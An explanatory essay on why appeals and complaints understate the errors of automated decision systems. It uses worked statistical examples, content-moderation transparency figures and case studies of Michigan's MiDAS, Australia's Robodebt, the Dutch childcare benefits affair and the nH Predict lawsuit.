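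The data in the study of 51,299 denials don't show whether the patient or the provider contested a claim. Horný said the team first thought of patients phoning their insurers, but came to realise that providers could be the ones contesting claims. A provider would much rather collect one payment from an insurer than chase many patients for small sums. Poorer patients' denials may therefore be challenged less often because their clinics lack billing staff, not because the patients are more resigned.

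Providers also have to weigh the cost of appealing. *Variation in medical claim denials* cites a study in which appeals cost roughly half of the denied revenue. At that price, a provider that expects to recover either the full amount or nothing would need about an even chance of winning for an appeal to be worthwhile.

### Telling resignation from other reasons

Resigned acceptance can occur because people expect an appeal to fail or because appealing is too burdensome. People may also stay silent because they don't know they can appeal, or because they have lost too little to care. The table adapts the example to each case.

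| Reason for silence | Situation | Expected gain, as the patient sees it | What might lead her to appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | She doesn't know she can appeal a $1,000 refusal | She never considers it | A clear notice |
| Futility | She thinks she has a 20% chance, and an appeal costs $300 | −$100 | Good evidence that people like her win |
| Burden | She thinks she has an 80% chance, but an appeal costs $900 | −$100 | A simpler process, a helper, or software that drafts the appeal |
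| Small loss | She thinks she has an 80% chance, but the claim is worth $50 and an appeal costs $60 | −$20 | Probably nothing, and she may be right not to bother |

An analyst can't use insurers' records to tell the first three apart, because each appears as a $1,000 denial without an appeal. The records show the amount at stake, so the analyst can at least examine large and small losses separately.

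Small losses may explain much of the silence in the insurance study. OR Manager reports that a successful challenge saved the patient $136 on average. With about an even chance of winning, a patient could expect to gain about $68, which might not justify an afternoon on the phone. The uncontested claims may have been worth even less, since people have more reason to contest larger bills. But the small sums can't easily explain the difference by income, because $136 matters more to a poor household than to a rich one.

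Ignorance doesn't clearly explain the difference either. The study found no association between patients' education and whether anyone contested their denials, though better-educated patients would probably know more about their rights. This is weak evidence, because a provider's billing office may know the rules even if the patient doesn't. Horný thinks the burden of contesting a denial is a likely explanation, since people in low-paid jobs often can't spend hours on the phone during the working day.

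Surveys can distinguish the reasons better than records can, as the Commonwealth Fund's figures show, but they are less effective at separating futility from burden. Someone who says that an appeal "wouldn't make a difference" may think they are unlikely to win, or may mean that winning wouldn't be worth months of effort. People may also find it easier to blame the system than to admit that they missed a deadline.

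An insurer could get a clearer answer by sending everyone a clear notice of the right to appeal, then telling one random group of patients how often similar appeals succeed and offering another random group help with the paperwork. If appeals rose mainly in the first group, low expectations had probably kept people silent. If they rose mainly in the second, the burden of paperwork probably mattered more. If appeals barely changed in either group, the insurer would still have to find out whether patients had accepted the refusals as correct, had too little at stake, or, like the woman from El Salvador, didn't want to cause trouble.

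## What can overseers learn from the appeals that do arrive?

Overseers can treat the number of successful appeals as a minimum count of a system's errors, provided the reviewers who granted them were right. They can't get the total from appeals alone, because it also depends on how many wronged people didn't appeal. So a fall in successful appeals can mean either that the system is making fewer errors or that fewer people are contesting them.

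### Two systems with the same record

Suppose two agencies each use software that issues 100,000 denials a year. In System A, 5% of denials are wrong, and 40% of the people wrongly denied appeal. In System B, 20% are wrong, but only 10% of the people wrongly denied appeal. In both systems, everyone who appeals a wrong denial wins, and 1% of the people rightly denied appeal and lose.

| | System A | System B | System A, a year later |
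|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong denials | 5,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Share of wronged people who appeal | 40% | 10% | 15% |
| Successful appeals | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,500 |
| Unsuccessful appeals | 950 | 800 | 900 |
| Appeal rate | 2.95% | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| Overturn rate | 68% | 71% | 62.5% |
| Reversal rate | 2% | 2% | 1.5% |
| Wrong denials that stand | 3,000 | 18,000 | 8,500 |

An overseer sees the appeals and the rates calculated from them, and these figures are almost identical for the two systems, even though System B leaves six times as many wrong denials uncorrected.

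The last column shows what happens if System A's error rate doubles while the share of wrongly denied people who appeal falls to 15%, perhaps because the agency took the phone number off its letters. The number of wrong denials that stand almost triples, but reversals fall by a quarter and the overturn rate falls too, so the agency could report an improvement.

A little algebra explains why the counts can't settle the matter. Let *e* be the share of denials that are wrong, *w* the share of wronged people who appeal, and *r* the share of rightly denied people who appeal. The record contains two numbers:

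- successful appeals as a share of denials, which equal *e* × *w*
- unsuccessful appeals as a share of denials, which equal (1 − *e*) × *r*.

That makes two equations with three unknowns, so overseers can't calculate the error rate from appeals alone. If 2% of all decisions are reversed on appeal, the error rate could be 5% if 40% of wronged people appeal, 20% if 10% do, or 50% if 4% do. Collecting data for longer doesn't help, because people's willingness to appeal may change from year to year.

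Similar coincidences occur in real data. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) covers removals in the European Union from January to June 2025. Users complained about 2.6% of the removals for cybersecurity violations and got 94% of that content restored. They complained about 21% of the removals for hateful conduct but got only 12% of that content restored. In both categories, about 2.5% of all removals were reversed. These rates are approximate because some complaints concern earlier removals. Facebook's cybersecurity filter might make few mistakes, nearly all of which people contest, or it might make many that almost nobody contests.

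Platforms nevertheless use complaint and appeal figures as alarms. X, formerly Twitter, re-examines an automated tool if complaint or overturn rates change significantly, and Meta may investigate if the volume or success rate of appeals looks abnormal. An alarm set to detect rises would not have gone off as System A got worse. Engineers would also have to treat a fall in complaints as a possible sign of a fault.

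Appeal counts sometimes give a useful warning. Davy, in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, reports that Meta's actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled in late 2024, to 66.6 million in a quarter. The number of appeals stayed level, but the number of successful appeals more than doubled. Davy plausibly infers that Meta was blocking at least some additional legitimate content. But because enforcement had also roughly doubled, the rise in successful appeals doesn't by itself show that a larger share of Meta's actions was wrong.

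### Why the overturn rate is not the error rate

If 80% of appeals succeed, it is tempting to conclude that about 80% of denials are wrong. That would follow only if wronged people were no more likely to appeal than anyone else. In the notation above,

successful appeals ÷ unsuccessful appeals = [*e* ÷ (1 − *e*)] × [*w* ÷ *r*].

System A makes one wrong denial for every 19 correct ones, but the people it wrongly denies are 40 times as likely to appeal as those it correctly denies. Successful appeals therefore outnumber unsuccessful ones by 40 to 19, which gives the overturn rate of 68%. System B makes one wrong denial for every four correct ones, and wrongly denied people are ten times as likely to appeal, so the ratio is 10 to 4.

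This problem, which statisticians call selective verification, arises when the decisions someone checks differ from the ones nobody checks. Medical researchers face it when they evaluate screening tests. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of the blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors usually recommend a biopsy only if the result is above a threshold, so researchers know little about how many men below it have cancer. In the study's simulations, a standard correction worked poorly when there were few missed cases to learn from.

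The correction would be even less reliable for appeals. It assumes that among men with the same test result, those who have a biopsy are no more likely to have cancer than those who don't. But people who receive the same denial letter choose whether to appeal, partly based on facts the agency doesn't have, such as, in the case of the woman on home care, where her son lives.

Lenders face a related difficulty that researchers call the selective labels problem. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes it as having to evaluate a new system with data produced by the existing one. A bank learns whether the people it lends to repay, but never whether the people it refused would have. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research in which testing lending algorithms on approved applicants systematically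 misrepresented their accuracy and fairness for all applicants.

Which decisions people appeal can also depend on factors unrelated to whether the decision was right. *Fairness Drift* (2026) examines property tax in Cook County, Illinois, where the assessor introduced a new valuation algorithm and owners can appeal the results. Both the number of appeals and the resulting reductions rose steeply with home value. An assessor who learned about mistakes only from appeals would therefore learn mostly about expensive homes. The assessor's record of appeals is also incomplete, because owners can go directly to a separate review board. Each year, about 4% of the properties with no appeal to the assessor get a reduction from the board.

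Unrepresentative appeals don't necessarily do much harm to the final outcome. The new algorithm had made valuations less unfair to owners of cheaper homes, and *Fairness Drift* found that appeals did not cancel this improvement. But the appeals were still a poor sample of the algorithm's mistakes.

### The range for Medicare Advantage

If we suppose for now that appeal reviewers are always right, an overseer can work out the lowest and highest error rates that fit the record without assuming anything about who appeals. In Medicare Advantage in 2024, according to KFF, people appealed 11.5% of denials and at least partly won 80.7% of those appeals.

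The error rate is lowest if every denial that nobody appealed was correct. The only errors are then the ones that appeals reversed:

0.115 × 0.807 ≈ 0.093, or 9.3% of denials.

It is highest if every denial that nobody appealed was wrong:

0.093 + 0.885 = 0.978, or 97.8% of denials.

The remaining 2.2% are denials that insurers upheld on appeal. The two limits are 88.5 percentage points apart, which is the share of denials that nobody appealed, so the range always widens when fewer people appeal. At Kaiser, where people appealed only 1.6% of denials, the range runs from 0.8% to 99.2%. Kaiser's low reversal rate might reflect excellent decisions, but the appeals provide almost no evidence of that.

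The upper limit of 97.8% on the share of denials that are wrong is implausibly high, and a mild assumption lowers it. If people with stronger cases are more likely to appeal, unappealed denials should be wrong no more often than appealed ones, so the overall error rate can't exceed the overturn rate of 80.7%. That still leaves a very wide range, and the assumption may not hold, because whether someone appeals may depend more on a clinic's billing staff than on the strength of the case.

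The lower limit may also be too high, because some appeals succeed only after the doctor supplies a missing document. In those cases, the insurer may have followed its rules in both the denial and the reversal. If such cases made up 60% of reversals, the share an Illinois medical group reported for its own successful appeals, the lower limit would fall from 9.3% to 3.7%.

A reversal recorded as "new documents received" could still conceal an error by the insurer. The federal health department's inspector general, HHS OIG, found cases in which insurers said a request lacked documents even though the patient's existing medical records were sufficient to support it. The error rate could also be above the upper limit of 97.8% if reviewers wrongly upheld some denials.

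The same inspector general provided a figure inside the range by checking denials whether or not anyone had appealed them. The American Hospital Association, or AHA (2022), reported that this review of a random sample from 15 large insurers in 2019 found that 13% of denied coverage requests met Medicare's rules. That year, people appealed 7.5% of denials and won a little over 80% of those appeals, so insurers reversed roughly 6% of all denials. Even if every reversal corrected a denial of a request that met the rules, appeals would have fixed only about half of such denials. The comparison is approximate because the appeal figures cover all Medicare Advantage insurers.

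### A minimum that silence can't undermine

In *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026) turn the lower limit into a test of whether an online platform has kept a promise about accuracy. All three work at Meta. Their paper is theoretical and doesn't apply the test to any platform's records.

The platform first declares an error budget, *b*, the largest share of its removals that may be wrong. It then makes *D* automated removals and reverses *R* of them on appeal. The number of wrong removals, *F*, is unknown. "Wrong" here means inconsistent with the platform's own rules, so the test can't show whether the rules are good.

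The argument rests on six assumptions, which the paper numbers from A0 to A5:

- A0: Every reversal the platform counts concerns one of the *D* removals. Reversals of last year's removals don't count.
- A1: The platform counts each reversed removal only once.
- A2: The reviewer used the same evidence, context and version of the rules as the original decision, and was no more lenient.
- A3: A reversal means that the removal really was wrong under those rules.
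- A4: If the platform also audits a sample of removals, its margin of error is sound and the choice of sample doesn't depend on who appealed.
- A5: The error budget applies to this particular set of removals, and the platform fixed it before seeing the results.

Under A0 to A3, each reversal identifies a different wrong removal, so *R* can't be greater than *F*. In practice reviewers sometimes restore a post by mistake, out of goodwill or because of new evidence. If ε is the share of such reversals, then

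*F* ≥ (1 − ε)*R*.

The formula holds no matter who appeals. Every genuine reversal is a wrong removal, so *F* can't be smaller than the number of wrong removals already found. If only the angriest or best-educated users appeal, *R* will be far below *F* and the minimum won't be very informative. An estimate of the total, however, assumes that the people who appealed are representative of those who didn't, and it can be too high or too low if they aren't.

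In the paper's example, a platform makes a million removals, reverses 47,000 of them on appeal and has an error budget of 3%, or 30,000 wrong removals. The reversals alone come to 4.7% of removals, so the platform has apparently missed its target. It could reply that some reversals didn't correct real errors, but it would have met the target only if the share of such reversals, ε, were at least 1 − 30,000/47,000, or 36.2%.

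An overseer can tell that a platform has missed its target before all the appeals arrive, because later appeals can only add to the count of reversals. If every reversal is genuine, the platform has missed its target once the count passes 30,000, about 64% of the final figure.

The test would not flag either system in the earlier example. System A's 5% error rate and System B's 20% both exceed a 3% error budget, but each system has a reversal rate of only 2%. Agarwal and colleagues accept this limit and insist that passing does not show a platform is accurate. In some cases, no platform can fail the test. If users may appeal only 2% of removals, for example, reversals can't exceed 2%. Agarwal and colleagues say the platform should then report the result as uninformative.

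A2 would often fail for health insurers, because doctors send new documents with an appeal. Suppose Medicare Advantage insurers had promised to get no more than 5% of denials wrong. They reversed 9.3% of denials, which would suggest they had broken the promise only if at least 54% of those reversals corrected real errors. If the Illinois group's experience were typical, only 40% would have done so, and the reversals wouldn't show whether the insurers had kept their promise.

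### Promises and audits

Complaints can also reveal violations that a platform missed, because users report posts it wrongly left up. In another of the paper's examples, the platform makes a million removals and confirms 140,000 reports of violations it had missed. Even if every removal was correct, the platform caught at most 1,000,000 out of 1,140,000 violations, or 87.7%. This upper limit holds only if the million includes everything the platform removed for that type of violation.

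Overseers can also compare the reversals with the platform's own audit. If an audit finds that at most 5% of removals were wrong, but appeals reverse 6%, then either the audit's limit is too low or one of the assumptions fails. Agarwal and colleagues say they built this check first and then found that it doesn't measure the quality of moderation. When moderation gets worse and the audit correctly detects this, the limit rises too, so the check doesn't flag a problem. It is still useful for exposing a faulty audit.

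The test also needs a target that the platform set in advance, which the EU's Digital Services Act doesn't require. The act does require platforms to publish indicators of how accurate their automated tools are, but it doesn't define accuracy. A platform can therefore base its indicator on appeals, in which case appeals can't be used as an independent check on it. The platform could then improve its published accuracy by granting fewer appeals, without correcting any mistakes.

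Meta publishes an indicator much like this. For the first half of 2025, it reported an "automation overturn rate" of 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram combined. This is the share of everything Meta's automated tools acted on that Meta later restored, so it is closer to a reversal rate. Meta considers it a rough guide to accuracy, while acknowledging that some restored content wasn't removed in error and that some content removed in error is never restored. As System A shows, such a rate can give the wrong idea of a system's accuracy.

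For posts on Facebook, the rate ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese. Meta's software may be worse at Maltese. Maltese speakers may also complain more often, or reviewers may be more willing to restore their posts. Davy recounts that a group of experts Facebook commissioned told the company in 2019 that it should publish reversal rates, but not as its only public measure of accuracy. Davy adds that platforms have an advantage over criminologists, who have to estimate how many crimes go unreported, because platforms can check a sample of their own decisions.

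### Estimating the errors that nobody appealed

A minimum is of limited use to an overseer who wants to know how many people a system has harmed. The legal scholar Sebastian Schwemer pointed out in 2024 that complaints understate a platform's errors, because not everyone who is wronged complains. According to Agarwal and colleagues, he proposed using an estimate of the share of errors that nobody appeals.

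If appeals correct 40% of wrong denials, then 2,000 reversals imply 2,000 ÷ 0.4 = 5,000 errors. If they correct 10%, the same 2,000 reversals imply 20,000. This method works for both System A and System B if the analyst knows which percentage to use, but the percentage can't be calculated from the appeals alone, and it can change. An analyst who measured 40% for System A and used it again a year later, when there were 1,500 reversals, would estimate 1,500 ÷ 0.4 = 3,750 errors. That is a quarter fewer than the year before, although the true number had doubled to 10,000.

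Agarwal and colleagues avoid the problem by not estimating the total. This makes their conclusion harder to dispute but also narrower. Their test can prove that a platform broke a promise, but not how many people it wronged. Schwemer's approach could be used to estimate that number roughly, if someone could find the missing percentage.

One way to look for it is capture-recapture, a method that ecologists developed for counting wildlife. Suppose they catch 100 fish in a lake, tag them and put them back. Later they catch another 100, and 20 have tags. Since a fifth of the second catch is tagged, the first catch was probably about a fifth of all the fish, so the lake holds about 500. In general, the estimate is the size of the first catch times the size of the second, divided by the number caught both times.

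An overseer could apply the same method to two lists of errors, such as wrong denials that appeals reversed and wrong denials that a charity found. But the method assumes that being on one list doesn't make an error more or less likely to be on the other, and that every error is equally likely to be found. Neither assumption is plausible for denials. *Dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (2020) notes that severe cases may be more likely to turn up in both samples. Agarwal and colleagues similarly point out that in moderation, an obviously wrong removal is more likely both to prompt an appeal and to look wrong to an auditor.

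A calculation for System B shows how much this can matter. Suppose that 10,000 of its 20,000 wrong denials are obvious and 10,000 are subtle. Appeals correct 19% of the obvious ones and 1% of the subtle ones, or 2,000 in total. The charity separately finds the same proportions, so its list also has 2,000. About 362 denials will be on both lists, nearly all of them obvious. The estimate is then

2,000 × 2,000 ÷ 362 ≈ 11,000,

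which is little more than half the true number. The subtle errors are almost invisible to both methods, so neither list gives any hint of how many there are.

The estimate can also be too high. People who win an appeal have no reason to ask a charity for help, so very few cases might appear on both lists. If only 20 did, the estimate would be 200,000 wrong denials, twice as many as System B issued.

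Researchers in other fields know these problems well. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends using at least three sources, so that analysts can check whether two of them depend on each other. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (2021) recalculates a casualty estimate under different assumptions about the dependence between lists. The estimate rose as the assumed dependence grew, but it stayed within a factor of ten of the original. That might be precise enough to learn the scale of a disaster, but it isn't precise enough for an overseer, because the error rates of Systems A and B differ only by a factor of four.

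The one reliable way to make the lists independent is to draw one of them at random from all the decisions. *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* (Doerfler, Mao and colleagues, 2025) uses this design to count cases of disease. The other list then does not have to be representative. But the random sample provides a valid estimate of the total by itself, and the other list only makes that estimate more precise. For denials, the random sample would be an audit, and the appeals would supplement it.

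### When software learns from unappealed decisions

Organisations often retrain software on its past decisions, and to do so they need to label which of those decisions were right. Appeals are an easy source of labels. A developer can mark every reversed denial as wrong and every other denial as correct, but this assumes that people who didn't appeal agreed with the decision.

In System B, this would label 2,000 denials wrong and 98,000 correct, though 18,000 of those 98,000 were wrong. The labels would also spoil any test of the new software, and a developer who trusted the test would keep the old version. A version that repeated every old denial would match 98% of the labels, while one that made no mistakes would match only 82%, because it would disagree with the 18,000 false labels.

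Lockhart, Assefa and colleagues (2020), in *SURF*, studied a similar problem at the bank JPMorgan. In their setting, software labels items such as emails, and employees can correct the labels but may be too busy to do so. The researchers simulated this with images of handwritten digits and artificial users who sometimes failed to respond. They then tested several existing methods for working out the true labels from the responses, counting each missing response as agreement with the software.

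In one set of runs, the software mislabelled 75% of the images. Five users saw each image, and when they responded, they were wrong 25% of the time. One of the existing methods recovered 97% of the true labels when users always responded, but only 25% when they failed to respond 40% of the time, which is no better than the software did alone. Missing responses generally did more damage when the software made more mistakes.

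The researchers' method, SURF, estimates how often each user fails to respond. Someone who keeps letting labels stand when other evidence suggests they are wrong is probably not looking at them, so SURF gives that person's silence less weight. It worked well with busy users in most conditions, but less well when the users were usually wrong and the software was usually right.

SURF would be hard to use for denials because it depends on several people seeing the same item and on each person seeing many items. Usually only one claimant receives a particular denial, and that claimant may never receive another. Overseers therefore have no pattern from which to learn whether a claimant's silence means agreement.

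Developers don't have to label a decision correct just because nobody appealed it. Meta says it trains its tools on the decisions of human reviewers and regularly audits random samples of both human and automated decisions. It's unclear how many other organisations do this, and how many assume that an unappealed decision was right.

False labels also accumulate where people are least likely to complain. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a related effect in speech recognition. If a product works badly for non-native speakers, they may stop using it, leaving only native speakers in its future training data. This can skew the product further towards native speakers, and the problem is hard to detect because the data no longer include the people it fails.

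People who are wrongly denied and don't appeal stay in the data, but their denials are labeled correct. Suppose an insurer issues 10,000 denials to richer patients and 10,000 to poorer ones, and 10% are wrong in each group. If appeals correct 40% of the errors for richer patients and 10% for poorer ones, 96% of the richer group's denials will be labeled correct, compared with 99% of the poorer group's. Software trained on those labels would learn that denials are more likely to be correct for poorer patients. It might then deny them more often, and if they still rarely appealed, most of the new errors would enter the next round of training labeled as correct decisions.

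## Did silence hide the errors in the known failures of automated decision-making?

Silence hid tens of thousands of errors in Michigan's unemployment fraud system, but it wasn't the main reason Australia's Robodebt scheme or the Dutch childcare benefits affair lasted so long. People in both countries complained early, and some took their cases to tribunals or courts, but both governments carried on for years.

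A faulty system can survive because too few people complain, because officials treat each complaint as one person's problem, or because reviewers uphold wrong decisions. If too few people complain, more appeals would help expose the fault. They would help much less if officials close the cases they lose without looking for a wider fault. If reviewers keep upholding wrong decisions, more appeals could even do harm, because every failed appeal would look like further evidence that the system works.

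### Michigan: 44,000 errors that nobody had appealed

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the MiDAS software to identify benefit fraud and set penalties. Until August 2015 the software could do both without staff reviewing the case. Government Technology reports that Michigan's fourfold penalties were the highest in the country, and that the agency collected them from people's wages and tax refunds.

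The system flagged 53,633 cases as fraud, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The agency later rechecked these cases in stages, starting with those the software had decided alone. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) reports that 20,965 of the 22,427 cases reviewed (93%) were not fraudulent.

It then turned to about 28,000 cases in which staff had played some part. By May 2017 it had rechecked roughly half of them and reversed about 44% of those (Associated Press, 2017). Many findings were wrong even with staff involved, although staff may have prevented some errors or handled cases that were more likely to be fraud.

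The most direct evidence about silence comes from the agency's review of more than 62,000 cases in which people had received a fraud penalty and had not appealed. By August 2017, the agency had reversed about 44,000 of them, roughly 70%, and had begun refunding $20.8 million (WKAR, 2017).

Appeal records alone can't provide a figure like this. A developer who labelled every unappealed finding as correct would have been wrong about seven times in ten. The figure is limited, though, because the agency was reversing findings of fraud, and some of these people may still have been overpaid through an honest mistake.

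Many claimants may not have known that they could appeal. In a Guardian report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, the lawyer David Blanchard blamed this on how MiDAS was set up. Lawyers for the claimants also said that many of their clients refused ever to apply for unemployment benefits again, which protects them from another wrongful accusation but leaves them without benefits.

Some people in Michigan did appeal, and Government Technology reports that the judges' rulings, together with internal agency records, suggested problems with the data in MiDAS. Anyone who had compared those rulings might have suspected a common fault. Officials may therefore also have failed to learn from the complaints they received, but so many errors went unappealed that silence was still a large part of why the errors stayed hidden.

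The agency stopped letting the software decide alone in August 2015. It later promised to keep its reforms as part of a settlement of a federal lawsuit, announced in *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). The recheck grew to cover everyone only after Sander Levin, a member of Congress, saw the 93% figure and demanded a full review. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that people the system had wrongly accused could seek damages from the state, which then agreed to pay $20 million to settle their class action.

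### Robodebt: hundreds of rulings in private

In 2015 the Australian government began a scheme, later known as Robodebt, to recover benefits it believed it had overpaid. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a financial regulator's summary of the public inquiry, explains that the scheme covered payments going back to 2010–11 and relied heavily on income averaging. The software took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly across the year.

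Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first six months of a year, then lost their job and lived on benefits for the next six. Averaging would turn this into A$1,000 for each of the year's 26 fortnights. They would appear to have kept earning while claiming benefits, so the software would calculate a debt.

The department asked people to check their income details, but it used the average if they didn't reply or could no longer find their payslips. Silence therefore created debts as well as hiding mistakes.

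The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. An average could not lawfully prove a debt by itself, so these debts were invalid even if the government had overpaid some of these people. Nobody knows how many of them the department would have found to owe money if it had checked their payslips.

The public did object to Robodebt. APRA notes that the scheme was under heavy criticism by the end of 2016, yet it continued for almost three more years. People were also winning cases at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that reviews government decisions. Between 2016 and 2022, the tribunal's first tier made 431 decisions that questioned the legal basis for averaging, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*. The minister, Bill Shorten,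 gave the figure as 424 in *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*. Another 114 decisions accepted averaging, The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports. On these counts, about four in five decisions went against the department.

Hardly anyone outside the government knew about these rulings. The tribunal's first tier holds its hearings in private and doesn't publish its decisions. The tribunal usually publishes a ruling only if one side appeals to the second tier. People who had just won had no reason to appeal, and the department chose not to. The Royal Commission, quoted in The Canberra Times, found that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions" and kept using averages. It also found that the lack of appeals had protected the ministry responsible for benefits policy from bad publicity.

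Even inside the department, the rulings didn't reach everyone who needed them. In 2017, in one of the most important rulings on the subject, the tribunal found that Robodebts were not legally enforceable. Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the internal reviews for people who asked the department to reconsider a debt, told the Royal Commission that she had never read this decision, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023).

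Very few people reached the tribunal. It made 545 rulings on averaging, about one for every 700 people who wrongly paid. Many of the others may have given up earlier, believed the letter, or paid just to end the matter.

But silence doesn't explain why the scheme continued. Every averaged debt had the same legal fault, so one ruling would have been enough to expose it if the department had taken it seriously. The department received hundreds of rulings, although some came after the scheme ended. When a system makes a different mistake in each case, far more appeals are needed to expose the errors, because a ruling on one case reveals little about the others.

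In November 2019 the Australian Government announced that it would stop raising debts from averages alone, and the Federal Court found the scheme unlawful. The government later accepted that other institutions should have stopped the scheme long before the court did. *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) names the tribunal, the Commonwealth Ombudsman and the information commissioner's office among the checks that "did not or could not" end it. The tribunal's failure was unusual because most of its rulings on averaging were right. It could correct individual debts but couldn't make the department change its method.

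### The Dutch childcare benefits affair: years of failed appeals

The Dutch affair was only partly automated. The tax authority used a self-learning model to pick out suspicious applications for childcare allowance, but staff then checked them by hand. Investigators also stopped payments to whole groups of parents who used the same childcare provider before looking at each family's case.

The rules left staff little room for judgement. The Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a parliamentary inquiry, says that the cabinet rejected a hardship clause when it designed the law. The cabinet reasoned that the authority handled so many payments that it had to run like a machine, and that exceptions would get in the way.

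Under what became known as the "all or nothing" approach, Dutch parents could lose a whole year's childcare allowance over a missing signature or an unpaid part of their own contribution. The Council of State (Raad van State), the country's highest administrative court, gives an example in a review of its own conduct, *Lessen uit de kinderopvangtoeslagzaken* (2021). One family received €15,937 for 2014 and couldn't account for €2,174.30 of it, about 14%. Such a family had to repay the whole allowance.

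Between 2012 and 2019, officials judged that some 25,000 to 35,000 parents who owed money were guilty of malice or gross negligence, which meant they couldn't get an affordable repayment plan. A later random check, which gives the clearest count of errors, found that this label was unjustified by modern standards in 94% of cases. That figure includes cases in which officials hadn't properly recorded their reasons or hadn't told the parents what they were, so it doesn't mean that 94% of the parents had done nothing wrong.

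Parents did object to the authority's decisions, but its staff handled their objections slowly and without enough independence from the colleagues who had made the decisions. In 2014, in a case known as CAF 11, the authority stopped payments to 232 families who used the same childminding agency. It didn't tell them which documents were missing or inaccurate, so they had trouble explaining why the decision was wrong. Someone inside the authority later asked in a memo how it could have ignored objections for two years.

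Failed objections also helped convince politicians that the authority was right. Officials probably showed Eric Wiebes, the junior finance minister, figures for parents who had used another childcare provider, De Parel. After the authority had assessed the objections, 87% of these parents still had no right to the allowance. But the staff who assessed the objections were applying the same harsh rule as the staff who made the original decisions, so they could be expected to reach the same answer most of the time.

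### Why the Dutch courts took so long

Parents who went on to court often lost there too. From 2011 until October 2019, the Council of State accepted the "all or nothing" approach, although the law did not explicitly require it. In 2009, the government's lawyer had suggested judging each case on its merits, while calling the strict approach "arguable". The authority chose the strict approach and took the court's acceptance as permission to continue.

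By its own count, the Council of State issued about 1,600 rulings on childcare allowance between 2009 and 2020, so it did not lack cases. Judges in Rotterdam also warned it. Their district court was already reducing repayments in proportion to the parents' mistake, and it wrote to the Council of State to explain why. Judges from both courts discussed the letter at a meeting in February 2014, but the Council of State never answered it or dealt with its arguments in rulings.

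The court's review gives several reasons for the delay. Some judges and legal staff found it hard to question an established line of rulings because colleagues put so much weight on treating every case alike. The tax authority's representatives also assured the judges that parents could repay what they owed in manageable instalments, unless they had acted with malice or gross negligence. Given the 94% figure, that exception made the assurance much weaker than it sounded. The judges had little chance to discover this because disputes about how the authority collected debts went to a different court.

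In 2015 the Council of State began steering the hardest cases towards settlements, and about 100 ended this way. These families got a better result, but the court kept no record of the settlements and didn't tell the lower courts about them. It now believes that settling cases kept it from changing the rule for everyone. Australia's tribunal rulings similarly gave relief to people with strong cases, but the public learned nothing from them.

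Ministers treated the complaints they heard about as exceptions. In March 2017 the Council of State ruled that the authority had broken its own rules when it stopped payments in a CAF 11 case. Days later, Sandra Palmen, a specialist at the authority, advised her managers to compensate the parents. The managers discussed how to proceed but didn't follow her advice. In August the National Ombudsman published a report criticizing the authority's treatment of the same families.

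A month later, Wiebes told parliament that there was no evidence that parents had suffered unnecessarily. He later described this answer to the inquiry as "idiotic". His successor, Menno Snel, at first believed that CAF 11 was an isolated case that the authority had dealt with. He did not accept that the authority had wrongly treated these parents as potential fraudsters until June 2019, after questions from journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws. The Council of State abandoned "all or nothing" that October, and the government changed its own rules in December.

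The number of appeals did eventually matter. When the Council of State changed course, it explained that the many similar cases before it had gradually shown how badly the rule hurt families. In its 2021 review, it apologised for waiting too long. A second parliamentary inquiry was harsher and criticised the court for approving the rule even after its disastrous effects were known, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024).

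It's also debatable whether many of these decisions should be called errors. For eight years, the highest court agreed that the law required them. An auditor checking whether staff followed the rules would have passed many of the decisions that caused the scandal.

### nH Predict: a case still in court

A US lawsuit over refusals of medical care raises the question of silence more directly. nH Predict is a program that estimates how long a patient will need care, for example in a nursing home after a hospital stay. Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* reports that the families of two people who had died sued the insurer UnitedHealth over the program in 2023. They allege that the insurer used it to override doctors and wrongly deny care to members of its Medicare Advantage plans.

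Their complaint alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed their denials, and that more than 90% of the appealed denials were reversed. If both figures are right, appeals reversed about 0.18% of all denials, and the true error rate could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%. The alleged appeal rate is close to the 0.3% KFF reports for the ACA marketplace, and far below the 11.5% it reports for prior authorisation denials in Medicare Advantage.

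UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions, and objected to two of the plaintiffs' requests for information as resting on that "faulty premise". The court has not yet resolved that dispute. Judge John Tunheim dismissed several state-law claims but let the families argue that the insurer broke its contractual promise that clinical staff and physicians would decide coverage.

On 9 March 2026 the US District Court for the District of Minnesota, in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group* (2026), ordered the company to produce many of the documents that the plaintiffs had asked for. They include documents about:

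- how nH Predict works, and whether the company designed it to replace doctors' judgement
- the savings the company expected when it bought naviHealth, the firm behind the program
- how naviHealth evaluated and paid the staff who recommended how much care patients should get
- government investigations into the company's use of AI for these decisions
- what the company's internal AI Review Board did to oversee the program.

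The company doesn't have to hand over the program's source code, data or rules. The order also cites a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase could mean that the program caused wrongful denials, or that the insurer had previously approved care patients didn't need.

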